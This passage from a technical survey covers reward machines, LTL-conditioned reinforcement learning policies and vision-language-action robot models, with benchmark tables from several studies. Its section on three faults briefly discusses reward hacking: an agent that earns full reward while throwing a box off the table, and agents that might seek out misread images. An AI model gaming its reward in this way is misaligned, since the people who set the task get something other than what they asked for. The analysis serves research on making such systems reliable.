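The drawer calculation still assumes that errors are independent from step to step. On the robot-arm recordings, the vision-language model labelled only every tenth frame, and Parac and Ardon filled in the labels for the frames between. One misreading can therefore cover about ten frames, which is more than enough to make the belief assign a probability of nearly 1 to something false.

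### How well the parts worked

Parac and Ardon tested the generated machines on twelve tasks, with ten attempts at each. All 120 machines matched the experts' versions when the language model was given the experts' propositions, and 114 matched when it also wrote the propositions. The six failures were all malformed, for instance because two edges from the same state could apply at once. Software can detect that kind of mistake and prompt the model to try again. Splitting the tasks into parts improved accuracy, as only 87 of 120 machines were right when the model had to write each one in one piece.

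The notes on physical constraints gave the model a lot of help, though. The notes for the grid say that "red" alone matches two different objects, the same ambiguity that caused the error in the LTL formula for Logic in Ground-Compose-Reinforce. Another note tells the model to add failure edges for out-of-order pickups whenever a task has a strict order.

Agents reached success rates of 0.95 to 1.00 in the grid environment, where the labels were almost perfect. The other two environments were harder. OGBench-Scene is a simulated robot arm with a drawer, a window, two locks and a cube. MiniWorld-Pickup is a 3D room in which the agent collects coloured boxes and balls and sees only what is in front of it. The table compares four versions of the reward-machine approach with the better of the two whole-task rewards from the same vision-language model. Each figure is an average success rate over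 five runs.

| Task | Whole-task reward | Most likely label | Independent updates | Full belief (RM-VLM) | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: open drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Arm: close and lock both | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Arm: cube in drawer | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Arm: cube in drawer, open window | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
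| Room: three boxes in order | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Room: all six objects in colour order | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Room: three balls in order, no boxes | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Room: ball, box, ball | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

In the room, the labels were reliable and the tracking method made little difference. Even with true labels, the agent scored only 0.58 on the task that forbids boxes, so most of the failures on that task came from the agent not learning to act well rather than from misread symbols.

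On the robot arm, the full belief clearly beat the simpler methods on three tasks. Independent updates did no better than taking the most likely label, which suggests that most of the gain came from the physical knowledge rather than from probabilities alone. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the machines for the full belief also had states, such as "drawer unlocked", that the simpler versions lacked.

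The whole-task rewards came from a general-purpose model, and a specialised one might do better. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller vision-language model to estimate a robot's progress, using videos from 24 sources. Its estimates fell within 0.2 of the target on a scale from 0 to 1 for 50.6% of test images, up from 42.0% before training. The targets are rough, because they assume that progress rises steadily with time. Training also wouldn't give a model that sees a single image a record of earlier steps. The lack of that record was the main weakness of whole-task scoring in Parac and Ardon's memory test. Parac and Ardon fixed it by splitting each recording where the agent reached its first goal, but they found that moment using the vision-language model's own labels, so errors in those labels can make the memory wrong too.

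### Where RM-VLM fails

The clearest failure is the task of closing the drawer and window and then locking both, known as Close+Lock. With true labels the agent succeeded 97% of the time, and with the model's labels 53%. These are the accuracies of the labels:

| Proposition | Share of frames where true | Accuracy of the vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer unlocked | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| Window unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% |
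| Cube in drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% |
| Drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% |
| Window fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% |

The model was less accurate about the window than a program that always answered "no", which would be right 63.9% of the time. The model's precision and recall imply that it answered "open" for 40% of the frames with an open window and about 30% of the others, so its answer is almost no evidence of whether the window was open.

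Parac and Ardon blame these labels for the result, since Close+Lock is the only task that requires detecting a closed drawer and window. But the agent scored 0.98 on the task of opening both, which depends on the same two propositions. The learning algorithm also matters, since Flow Q-Learning, a different offline algorithm, reached 0.92 on Close+Lock with the same labels and rewards, although it did worse on both cube tasks (0.61 and 0.47). Bad labels therefore made the task harder but not impossible to learn, perhaps because some of the errors average out over a million recorded steps.

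The label-flipping test in the grid shows how each tracking method copes as errors become more common:

| Flip probability | Logic: most likely label | Logic: independent updates | Logic: full belief | Safety: most likely label | Safety: independent updates | Safety: full belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
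| 2% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

The full belief is least affected by label errors because most single flips produce an impossible label. On an empty square, the probability of a false "red" is 2%, but a false red circle requires two flips in the same step, which has a probability of $0.02^2 = 0.04\%$. Even so, a 2% error rate reduces the agent's successes on Logic by a fifth.

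Random flips are also the easiest errors for this method to handle, because they are independent and the agent can't cause them. Parac and Ardon let agents practise on labels from the vision-language model only in the grid, where the small network reproduced the true labels almost perfectly. Their other agents learned from fixed recordings, so they couldn't seek out misread pictures. It is therefore still unknown whether a belief would stop an agent from seeking out such pictures during practice.

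RM-VLM also relied on more human help than its description suggests:

- The probabilities of true labels in each machine state came from experts, like the propositions and machines used for policy learning. The language model matched these probabilities in 119 of 120 attempts, but no experiment ran the whole chain from a sentence to a trained agent.
- The classifier's error rates came from trajectories with true labels. On Logic with 5% flips, assuming half the true rate did no harm, but assuming twice the rate cut success from 0.52 to zero.
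- As in the grid, the policy that recorded the room data was already pursuing one of the test tasks. It chose a helpful action at least 90% of the time. The arm data came from a standard collection of general play.
- During training, Parac and Ardon tested each agent regularly against the true task and kept the best version. Someone without a simulator would have to judge those test episodes by hand.

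Compared with Ground-Compose-Reinforce, which needs a true label for every proposition at every recorded step, this is still a large saving.

### Three faults that look alike from the reward

An agent can earn its full self-generated reward and still disappoint the person who gave the instruction, for three different reasons:

| Fault | Example | What the machine pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation | The person wants both red objects before any blue one, and the formula requires only one | The wrong task |
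| Wrong label | The classifier outputs "gold" when the robot digs up pyrite | The right task, wrongly detected |
| Omission | The person wants the boxes lifted and kept safe, and the machine mentions only lifting | Part of what the person wanted |

The agent's reward curve looks the same in all three cases, so finding the fault takes some other kind of check.

A readable specification helps most with a wrong translation, because a person can compare it with the instruction or judge example runs.

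The machine doesn't reveal wrong labels. The edge "red box lifted" looks the same whether the classifier is perfect or responds to a gripper pressed against the box. Li and colleagues acknowledge that formal specifications can partly guard against reward hacking but that the propositions may still be ambiguous. Someone has to compare the labels with the observations, preferably those that the trained agent visits and not a random sample. The machine makes this check easier than a network that scores the whole task would, because it lists the transitions that success depends on. A successful episode of Pickup-Each-Box depends on just three, so a reviewer can look at those three moments and check whether the arm was really holding the box.

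Omissions are harder to notice because the reader has to think of something that isn't there. In Pickup-Each-Box, an agent that lifts the red box and then throws it off the table can still earn the full reward by lifting the other two. No formula over DrawerWorld's eleven propositions could rule this out, since no proposition describes a box on the floor.

Reading a short list of propositions can still help someone spot a mismatch with the instruction. The list for OGBench-Scene includes "window is fully open" but has no proposition for a closed window. A machine for Close+Lock can therefore require only that the window is not fully open, which a half-open window satisfies. Someone who compares the list with the instruction "close the open drawer and window" has a fair chance of noticing this, even without knowing any logic. But the list would not remind them to mention something it leaves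 out, such as a glass of water next to the drawer.

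## Policies that follow a new formula without further training

Ground-Compose-Reinforce reuses its labelling function and primitive value functions for every task but trains a new policy each time, which took up to 16 hours per task in DrawerWorld. That is too slow for a robot that receives a new instruction every few minutes. A formula-conditioned policy avoids the delay by taking the formula as input. The agent practises on many randomly generated tasks and can then attempt a new one immediately. Skill Machines also avoid retraining, but by composing value functions rather than training one network to act on any formula.

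If $D$ is a distribution over formulas, training looks for the policy that satisfies as many of them as possible on average:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\varphi \sim D,\ \tau \sim \pi \mid \varphi}\big[\mathbf{1}[\tau \models \varphi]\big]$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the trajectory $\tau$ satisfies the formula $\varphi$ and 0 otherwise. The policies in this section learn by trial and error, unlike the LTL-conditioned baseline policy in Li and colleagues' experiments, which only copied recorded actions.

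The network's input must include both the task and how much of it the agent has done. The methods differ mainly in how they build that input.

### Rewriting the formula after each step

The system in *LTL2Action* (2021) gives the policy only the part of the formula that the agent still has to satisfy. After every step, a procedure called progression, which came from research on planning in the 1990s, rewrites the formula using the current label $\sigma$. A proposition becomes "true" if it is in the label and "false" if it isn't. The main rules for temporal operators are:

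$$\text{prog}(\sigma, F\varphi) = \text{prog}(\sigma, \varphi) \vee F\varphi$$

$$\text{prog}(\sigma, \varphi\, U\, \psi) = \text{prog}(\sigma, \psi) \vee \big(\text{prog}(\sigma, \varphi) \wedge (\varphi\, U\, \psi)\big)$$

An example instruction for Li and colleagues' grid is to visit a red object at some point and to touch no blue object before reaching a green one.

$$F\,\text{red} \wedge (\neg\text{blue}\ U\ \text{green})$$

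Suppose the agent steps onto a red circle. The first half becomes true. In the second half, "green" is false and "¬blue" is true, so the rule gives false ∨ (true ∧ (¬blue U green)), which is just ¬blue U green. Other first steps lead to different remainders:

| First label | What remains |
|---|---|
| { } | F red ∧ (¬blue U green) |
| {red, circle} | ¬blue U green |
| {green, circle} | F red |
| {blue, circle} | false |

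The remaining formula serves the same purpose as a machine state. LTL2Action encodes the formula with a graph neural network, which passes information along the branches of the formula's syntax tree. The agent earns a reward of 1 when the formula becomes "true".

Some formulas never become true this way. G F red, for example, stays the same however often the agent visits a red object. LTL2Action therefore handles only tasks that the agent can finish.

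### Following a path through an automaton

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, separate the logic from the movement. Software first converts the formula into a Büchi automaton, a machine that accepts an infinite sequence if the sequence keeps returning to an accepting state. For a task that ends, the accepting state simply loops back to itself. The software then lists every path to such a loop and writes each path as a sequence of things to reach and things to avoid. The example formula has two paths:

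| Path | First reach | While avoiding | Then reach | While avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red first | red | blue, green | green | blue |
| Green first | green | blue, red | red | nothing |

The policy takes one of these sequences as input and never receives the formula itself. The agent chooses the sequence with the highest learned value. Suppose a row of blue objects stands between the agent and the nearest red object. Going to red first requires a detour around the row and takes 14 steps in total. Going to green first takes 9, because the agent may walk straight across the blue objects after visiting green. With a discount factor of 0.94, the values are about $0.94^{14} = 0.42$ and $0.94^{9} = 0.57$, so the agent goes to green first.

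Green is on the "red first" path's list of things to avoid only because touching it would move the automaton off that path, which does no harm here. Jackermeier and Abate found that avoiding every label that leaves the path was too restrictive, so their agent avoids a label only if it would reduce the expected value by at least a set threshold. This removes green from the list but keeps blue.

During training, the agent receives a random sequence in each episode. It earns 1 for completing the sequence, −1 for touching something it should avoid, and 0 otherwise. The sequences start short and get harder once the agent succeeds often enough.

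### New combinations and longer formulas

Jackermeier and Abate trained each method for 15 million steps in three environments. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each in two places. In ZoneEnv, a simulated robot drives between coloured zones, and in FlatWorld the coloured regions overlap, so several propositions can be true at once. DeepLTL's training sequences had at most three steps in LetterWorld and mostly one or two in the other environments. The comparison includes GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method that plans a route through the automaton but gives its policy only one symbol to reach at a time. If a row covers several formulas, the table gives the lowest and highest success rates.

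| Test formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combinations: 5 in LetterWorld | 41–79% | 82–100% | 97–100% |
| New combinations: 6 in ZoneEnv | 14–93% | 85–89% | 90–98% |
| New combinations: 5 in FlatWorld | 7–100% | 0–82% | 86–100% |
| Longer: 12 letters in order | 89% | 93% | 98% |
| Longer: 6 letters in order, each with one to avoid | 13% | 62% | 95% |

One of the LetterWorld formulas looks especially hard:

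$$\big((a \vee b \vee c \vee d) \Rightarrow F(e \wedge F(f \wedge F g))\big)\ U\ (h \wedge F i)$$

Until the agent reaches h, any visit to a, b, c or d requires it to visit e, f and g in order. But the agent can avoid a, b, c and d, go to h and then go to i, which is a two-step sequence much like those in training. In DeepLTL, software works through the logic of a new formula and often reduces it to a familiar sequence like this one. DeepLTL succeeded every time, in 9.5 steps on average, while GCRL-LTL took 25.6.

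A formula's length is a poor guide to its difficulty. DeepLTL succeeded 98% of the time on a formula whose automaton had 656 states, but only 82% of the time on the short formula ¬(a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d ∨ e) U (f ∧ F g), which requires the agent to avoid five letters in a crowded grid.

### Describing the state of an automaton

Listing every path can take too long, because even a moderately complex formula can have a huge number of them. SemLTL, the method in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026), avoids this by building each automaton state only when the agent reaches it. Each state is labelled with two formulas. The first is the remaining task, as in LTL2Action. The second tracks the current round of a repeating task and resets when the agent completes the round, which allows the method to handle G F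 red.

SemLTL turns these formulas into numbers that the policy can use. One measure, trueness, is the fraction of true/false assignments to a formula's temporal parts that satisfy the whole formula. F red ∧ (¬blue U green) has two parts, and both must hold, so its trueness is 1/4. Reaching red leaves one part and raises trueness to 1/2, while touching blue before green lowers it to 0. The policy receives the change in trueness that each label would cause, which for the original formula is +1/4 for red or green and −1/4 for blue.

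Trueness can't reveal contradictions, since F red ∧ G ¬red also scores 1/4 although nothing satisfies it. Trueness also covers only the next event, so a second set of numbers records which propositions will matter after each possible event. In the example, these numbers show that green is still needed after red.

In LetterWorld, SemLTL handled formulas that DeepLTL could not process. "Timeout" means that the method failed to choose a single action within ten minutes.

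| Task family | Average automaton states | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established test formulas | 9 | 67% | 98% | 98% |
| Alternative routes, with something to avoid at each stage | 233 | 57% | Timeout | 99% |
| Reach a goal while responding to triggers | 300 | 74% | Timeout | 100% |
| Alternative routes, with one thing to avoid throughout | 1,072 | 12% | Timeout | 91% |

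On the last family, SemLTL built an average of fewer than seven of the 1,072 states. DeepLTL succeeded with a 656-state automaton but timed out on one with 233 states. This can happen because its running time depends on the number of paths as well as the number of states.

A graph neural network can also encode the whole automaton. RAD-embeddings (2024) pretrains such an encoder on randomly generated automata. Jackermeier and Abate found that it matched DeepLTL's success rates on automata with four to eight states, although its agents took longer routes. On two automata with 15 and 19 states, it succeeded about 65% of the time, compared with 92% and 94% for DeepLTL. ARM-FM's text descriptions of machine states serve the same purpose.

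### New symbols

All these policies learn a separate embedding for each symbol or label, so a policy trained on red, green and blue has no representation of purple. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed symbols with predicates that take numbers. Instead of "red", a formula contains at(r, g, b), which is true when the robot is in a zone whose colour is close to those values. A small network converts the three numbers into an embedding, so similar colours get similar embeddings.

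PlatoLTL is an add-on for other methods. Cloete and colleagues mainly combined it with StructLTL, the system in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026). Like DeepLTL, StructLTL follows automaton paths, but it describes each step with a short Boolean formula instead of a list of labels. They trained the combined system on sequences of increasing difficulty and tested it on full LTL formulas.

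In one environment, a four-legged robot walks between zones whose four colours change in every episode. PlatoLTL reached success rates of 94.9% to 99.7% on the finite tasks. A version that divided each colour channel into 11 levels had to learn $11^3 = 1{,}331$ separate embeddings and generally did much worse.

Training and test colours come from the same range, so these results show that the policy can handle new values of a predicate it was trained on. A new kind of predicate, such as "the box is fragile", would need its own embedding network and more training.

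GenZ-LTL, a 2025 method, can follow formulas with new symbols by changing the observation. For each subgoal, a program converts the sensor readings into generic signals for "things to reach" and "things to avoid", so the policy does not need the target's colour as input. Cloete and colleagues point out that this works only if the observation can be divided by symbol and the pieces merged sensibly, which they could not do for their own environments.

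The hardest of those environments has a robot arm that must hold a cube of a given colour at a given position and angle. Random movement almost never achieves this, and without extra rewards the agent failed nearly every time on many of the tasks. Cloete and colleagues added shaping rewards based on rough, hand-written distance measures, such as the distance from the gripper to the cube. Success rates on the finite tasks rose to between 75.7% and 97.1%.

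Their shaping also fixes a problem with the minimum rule that Ground-Compose-Reinforce uses for "and". For "hold the cube and be at the target", the minimum of the two closeness scores draws the gripper to a point between the cube and the target, where it achieves neither. Cloete and colleagues mark "hold the cube" as persistent, meaning it usually stays true while the agent does something else. The score then depends only on persistent conditions until the agent meets them, and every state with the cube in hand scores higher than every state without it. Unlike Li and colleagues' method, this needs no recorded trajectories, but a person has to define a distance for each predicate and decide whether the predicate is persistent.

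### When the nearest subgoal is the wrong one

Suppose a warehouse robot must fetch a parcel and then a hammer. Two conveyor belts lead to separate rooms, and the robot can't come back from either. Both rooms contain a parcel, but only one contains a hammer. If the policy receives only "reach a parcel", it has no basis for choosing between the belts. In an experiment by Abate and colleagues, the second item was a hammer or a wrench with equal probability, and the hammer and wrench were in different rooms. A policy that pursues one subgoal at a time can succeed at most half the time. SemLTL learned to take the right belt, but its success rate stayed at 50% without the numbers that describe later parts of the task.

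Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) tested this weakness more widely in *Jaxolotl*. They reimplemented six methods in one code base and trained each ten times. Their software trains ten DeepLTL policies for ZoneEnv in 8.2 minutes, compared with 14 hours for the original code. In a simplified conveyor world, the deciding item could be up to 32 subgoals away. The success rates of GCRL-LTL and GenZ-LTL fell to 50% as soon as there was more than one subgoal, while those of the methods that give the policy the whole task generally stayed high.

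GCRL-LTL failed even though it selects a complete sequence of subgoals in advance. Its planner may select the right sequence, but the policy that moves the agent receives only the first subgoal, which doesn't indicate which belt the plan depends on.

A harder test used a version of ZoneEnv in which entering a purple zone removes all the green zones for the rest of the episode. An agent that needs to reach a green zone must therefore avoid purple zones until it has done so.

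| Method | Policy's input | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| StructLTL | Whole path | 92.7% |
| DeepLTL | Whole path | 83.6% |
| GenZ-LTL | Current subgoal | 70.0% |
| SemLTL | Whole remaining task | 67.5% |
| GCRL-LTL | Current subgoal | 66.9% |
| LTL2Action | Whole remaining task | 44.2% |

A policy therefore needs the whole task as input to plan ahead, but that input alone is not enough. SemLTL's input includes the later need for green, yet its policy did no better than the short-sighted ones.

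Short-sighted methods can still win on ordinary tasks, where the nearest subgoal is usually a good choice. These are the average success rates on finite tasks in the same study:

| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Robot arm | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 42% | 43% | 4% | 34% |
| GCRL-LTL | 94% | 93% | 55% | Not applicable |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 92% | 51% | 80% |
| SemLTL | 79% | 83% | 51% | 83% |
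| StructLTL | 90% | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| GenZ-LTL, full observation | 93% | 96% | 45% | 84% |
| GenZ-LTL, converted observation | 99% | 100% | 100% | Not applicable |

GenZ-LTL's near-perfect scores depend on the hand-designed conversion of its observations. When it received the full observation instead, its success rate on the robot arm fell from 100% to 45%. Among the methods that need no such conversion, StructLTL performed best across these tests.

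### Generating tasks and environments together

Random training formulas work well in LetterWorld because every letter is always present, so the agent can complete most tasks. In other environments, a random task may be impossible, such as opening a red door in a building that has none. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues studied this problem with random reward machines and random grids of up to six rooms. When they generated the two independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, and an agent trained on such pairs learned to solve almost none.

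Their method, ATLAS, keeps a collection of useful pairs and trains only on those. It scores each pair by estimated regret, the gap between the best possible return and what the agent currently expects:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \big(R_{max} - V(o_t)\big)$$

$R_{max}$ is the highest return the agent has ever earned on the pair, and $V(o_t)$ is its predicted return at step $t$. The score is low if the agent has never solved the pair, because $R_{max}$ is then 0, or if its predicted return is already high. The collection therefore fills with pairs that the agent can solve, but not yet reliably, and the share of solvable pairs in it rose to nearly 100% during training.

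One version also edits the pairs it has kept, for example by moving an object in the environment or adding a state to the reward machine. It learned faster early on, and it performed well even when it started from one room, one object and a one-step task. Turning off edits to either the task or the environment significantly reduced performance.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested a much simpler remedy, generating tasks using only the objects in each grid, and 83.4% of the resulting pairs were solvable. Plain random training then solved about 91.6% of their hand-designed test problems, the same as ATLAS. ATLAS is most useful when nobody knows in advance which tasks an environment allows.

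Branching was a source of difficulty, as was the order of subgoals. When the training tasks included branches as well as simple sequences, success on the hand-designed problems fell by about 35%. Some of those problems also test whether the agent plans ahead. In one, the agent has to face a square, but the task becomes impossible if it unlocks the blue door to reach the nearest one.

### What perfect labels hide

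The six methods in *Jaxolotl* all assume an accurate labelling function that reads the simulator's internal state. Cloete and colleagues also assume that the labels are given, as do Furelos-Blanco and colleagues. Pannacci and colleagues instead learned the labels from images along with the policy.

A wrong label can change the task. In the example formula, a mistaken "red" label deletes F red, and the agent never visits a red object. A mistaken "blue" label turns the whole formula into "false", which leaves the policy with no task to follow. As with a reward machine, later correct labels don't undo either mistake. Tracking a belief over machine states could reduce the damage, but these policies take a single formula or path as input and would need retraining to use a belief instead.

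Even with accurate labels, the policy of an agent with a camera would have to recognise a red object from a distance to know where to go. The labelling function only detects when the agent has arrived at one. The simulators make recognition easy. For instance, the "wrist camera" in Cloete and colleagues' robot-arm environment outputs a cube's colour, position and orientation as numbers.

Even with such clean observations, learning what each symbol refers to becomes harder as the vocabulary grows. Jackermeier and colleagues added symbols to the robot-arm environment during training but kept the test tasks the same. StructLTL's success rate dropped sharply beyond nine symbols, and GCRL-LTL and the full-observation version of GenZ-LTL had lost most of their success rate by eleven. Only the version of GenZ-LTL with converted observations was unaffected, because its program had already picked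 out what to reach and what to avoid.

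## How well large end-to-end models follow composed instructions

Formula-conditioned policies perform worse as their vocabulary of symbols grows. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) have no such fixed vocabulary. They take camera images and an ordinary sentence as input, and their developers train them on large collections of robot recordings, web images and text.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that controls several kinds of robot. It has about five billion adjustable weights in two main parts:

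1. A vision-language model reads images from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints, and a text prompt.
2. A smaller network, the action expert, turns the result into the next 50 motor commands, which cover one second of movement on most of the robots. It starts from random numbers and refines them in five steps. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands before the model computes new ones.

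Training maximises the probability of the recorded movements:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\big]$$

Here $o_{t-T:t}$ denotes the recent observations, $a_{t:t+H}$ the next commands and $C_t$ the prompt. This is behaviour cloning, as in Li and colleagues' small LTL-conditioned baseline, but the policy is conditioned on words instead of a formula, contains a pretrained model and learns from far more varied data. Some of the recordings show failures, so each can be labelled with a quality score from 1 to 5, and at run time the prompt always specifies a score of 5.

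A robot running π0.7 can make espresso, fold laundry and peel vegetables without extra training for each task. In four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than its predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6. It also folded a T-shirt with a robot that never folded laundry in the training data, about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts.

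The best systems still fail most tasks on some benchmarks. On RoboDojo, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the leading public policy in September 2026 succeeded 19.3% of the time, according to *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026). By December, a newer model led with 36.05%, according to the Chinese news site 环球网 in *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

### Following the words or recognising the scene

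A high success rate does not prove that a robot follows instructions. If every kitchen scene in the data comes with the same task, the robot can succeed without using the words at all. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure this risk with scene entropy, the uncertainty about the task that remains once the scene is known:

$$H = \sum_s p(s)\, H_s, \qquad H_s = \sum_t p(t \mid s) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(t \mid s)}$$

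$H_s$ is the uncertainty about the task $t$ within scene $s$. It is 0 bits for a scene with only one task and 4 bits for a scene with 16 equally common tasks. In LIBERO, a popular benchmark, two of the four task suites have 0 bits, and the average is 0.88 bits. Guo and colleagues built simulated scenes that average 3.78 bits, in which a robot has to use the instruction to know what to do.

They fine-tuned nine pretrained models on 75 tasks with 50 demonstrations each. Seven were VLAs and two were world action models, which also predict how the scene will change. The tests have four levels:

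- **L0:** a scene and instruction from training, such as picking up the block to the right of the red ball.
- **L1:** the same instruction after the red ball has swapped places with another object.
- **L2:** the original scene with a new combination of familiar words, such as the block to the left of the red cylinder.
- **L3:** a changed scene and a new combination.

Every movement the tests require also occurs in the training data. The table gives intent scores for π0.5, which had the highest average of the nine. An intent score gives credit for going to the right object or place even if the grip then fails.

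| Type of instruction | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
| Colours, sizes and shapes | 100.0% | 77.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| Routes and orientations | 85.0% | 66.9% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Order, negation and conditions | 84.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 22.9% |

The last row covers the kinds of instructions that reward machines express, such as "first do A, then do B" or "if A, do B, otherwise do C". In one L1 test, the condition is whether a bowl contains an object. Guo and colleagues removed the object, so the robot should have switched to the other branch.

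The older model π0 scored 98.2% on spatial relations at L0 and 0.0% at L1. These models still depended on the instruction, since π0.5 averaged 55.7% with the real one and 12.3% with a blank one. But the words seem to have worked mainly as labels for memorised movements.

No model completed more than 2% of the route tasks at L2. One test replaced "avoid passing over the red slab" with "pass over the green slab" and also reworded the final orientation, while the correct movement stayed the same. The two slab instructions are different formulas in temporal logic, G ¬over_red and F over_green. They require the same route only because the benchmark treats the two routes as a pair, so some of the failures may come from that convention.

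Using a newer vision-language model or more demonstrations helped little. Guo and colleagues asked the vision-language model inside the fine-tuned π0.5 twenty questions about a scene, and it answered three correctly. A newer model, Qwen3-VL, answered 19 correctly. But when they built a robot policy around it, the policy's intent score on colours, sizes and shapes fell from 67.9% at L0 to 6.3% at L1. Doubling the demonstrations for π0.5 from 25 to 50 per task raised its scores at every level but left the gap between L0 and L2 at about 55 percentage points.

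The training layouts probably explain part of the problem. Object positions differed by only one or two centimetres between demonstrations of a task, so a model could do well by memorising where to reach. Guo and colleagues did not test whether more varied layouts would help, and π0.7 was not among their nine models. Ai and colleagues ran a related test on π0.7. Their recordings always showed the robot putting trash in the bin and dishes in a tub, and they asked it to put trash in the tub and dishes in the bin. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors.

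Guo and colleagues also ran a small trial of π0.5 on a real robot. The model succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts at instructions it had seen in training and 6 of 40 attempts at new ones. Four of the six successes were on one instruction, to pick up the blue cube.

### The right skill at the wrong object

A robot that fails such a test may have lost the ability to grasp, or it may be grasping well in the wrong place. *Correcting Where, Preserving How* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated these two failures. It changed either the destination, the object to move, or the surrounding scene in familiar LIBERO tasks, one element at a time. A fourth set of tasks used an object the robot had never handled.

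| Model | Original tasks | One element changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 14.0% |
| π0 | 86.0% | 8.5% |
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 39.0% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 20.6% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6% | 13.0% |

Misunderstood language cannot explain all of this. When only the surrounding scene changed, the instruction was one that the models had trained on, yet four of the five succeeded at most 6.5% of the time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to visual shortcuts, in which a model ties its actions to irrelevant features of the image. They split the chance of completing a stage into two factors:

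$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{reaches the right object}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{reaches the right object})$$

To measure the second factor, they moved the gripper close to the correct object and then let π0.5 continue alone. Its rate of successful grasps rose from 64.5% to 95.8%, so the robot could still grasp objects but had been trying to do so in the wrong place.

Their remedy, ReGuide, leaves the VLA unchanged. A separate program finds the object and destination named in the instruction and predicts where the VLA is heading. If the two don't match, the program moves the gripper near the right object and returns control to the VLA. This raised π0.5's success on the changed tasks from 39.0% to 94.5% when the simulator supplied the objects' positions, and to 87.5% when the program found them by camera. On a real robot arm, success on new pairings and unfamiliar objects rose from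 15 to 90 out of 100 attempts.

ReGuide restores some of the structure that end-to-end training removed. It explicitly records which object and destination the current stage requires, and like a labelling function, it has to recognise both.

### Two tasks in one prompt

In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested instructions that contain more than one task. In the first task, a real robot put certain items in a storage box and closed it. In the second, it placed a named object on a named container. π0.5 succeeded more than 80% of the time on each task.

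It also did well when a person gave the two instructions one after the other, even with unfamiliar wording. But when a single prompt contained both tasks, its performance nearly collapsed. It typically tried to put every object into the storage box and never moved on to the second task. When the instructions were given separately, the person waited for the first task to finish before giving the second instruction, and so kept track of progress as a machine state would.

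However, supplying the order and timing is not always enough. In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 50 separate skills and tested them on 19 new pairs, such as one placement followed by another. They ran each pair 20 times in simulation under three conditions. In the first, the policy received the whole instruction. In the other two, it received one skill at a time in the correct order, and the signal to switch came from either a learned predictor or the simulator, which detected exactly when the first skill was complete.

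| Policy | Whole instruction | Correct order, predicted timing | Correct order and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motus | 10.0% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| FastWAM | 2.6% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| LingBot-VLA | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| π0.5 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The main obstacle was what Zhang, Yang and colleagues call the start state gap. In training, each skill began from a standard position. When two skills were combined, the second had to begin wherever the first had left the arm and the objects. With Motus, the same second skill could succeed or fail depending on which skill came before it.

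Training each skill from a wider range of starting positions raised success to 18.2% when the simulator supplied the order and timing. Resetting the robot between the two skills gave only 9.5%. Demonstrations of complete pairs are a poor substitute for training from varied starting positions. A model trained on some pairs succeeded 40.0% of the time on those pairs, but only 15.0% on pairs that partly overlapped with them and 4.4% on entirely different ones.

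These results also matter for reward machines, because a machine state supplies the order of the stages and the moment to switch, as the simulator did in the last column of the table. Li and colleagues' agent avoids the start state gap by practising the whole task, which teaches it to lift the blue box from whatever state it is in after lifting the red one. Skill Machines join separately learned skills without further practice, so they have to assume that the agent can carry out each stage from any state.

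### Better pretraining

Xu, Zhu and colleagues trace the failures to an imbalance in the data. A recording contains hundreds of different images and movements but only one instruction. A new action expert can therefore learn to predict movements mostly from the images and may never learn to use the words.

Their method, APT, trains in two stages, based on this factorisation:

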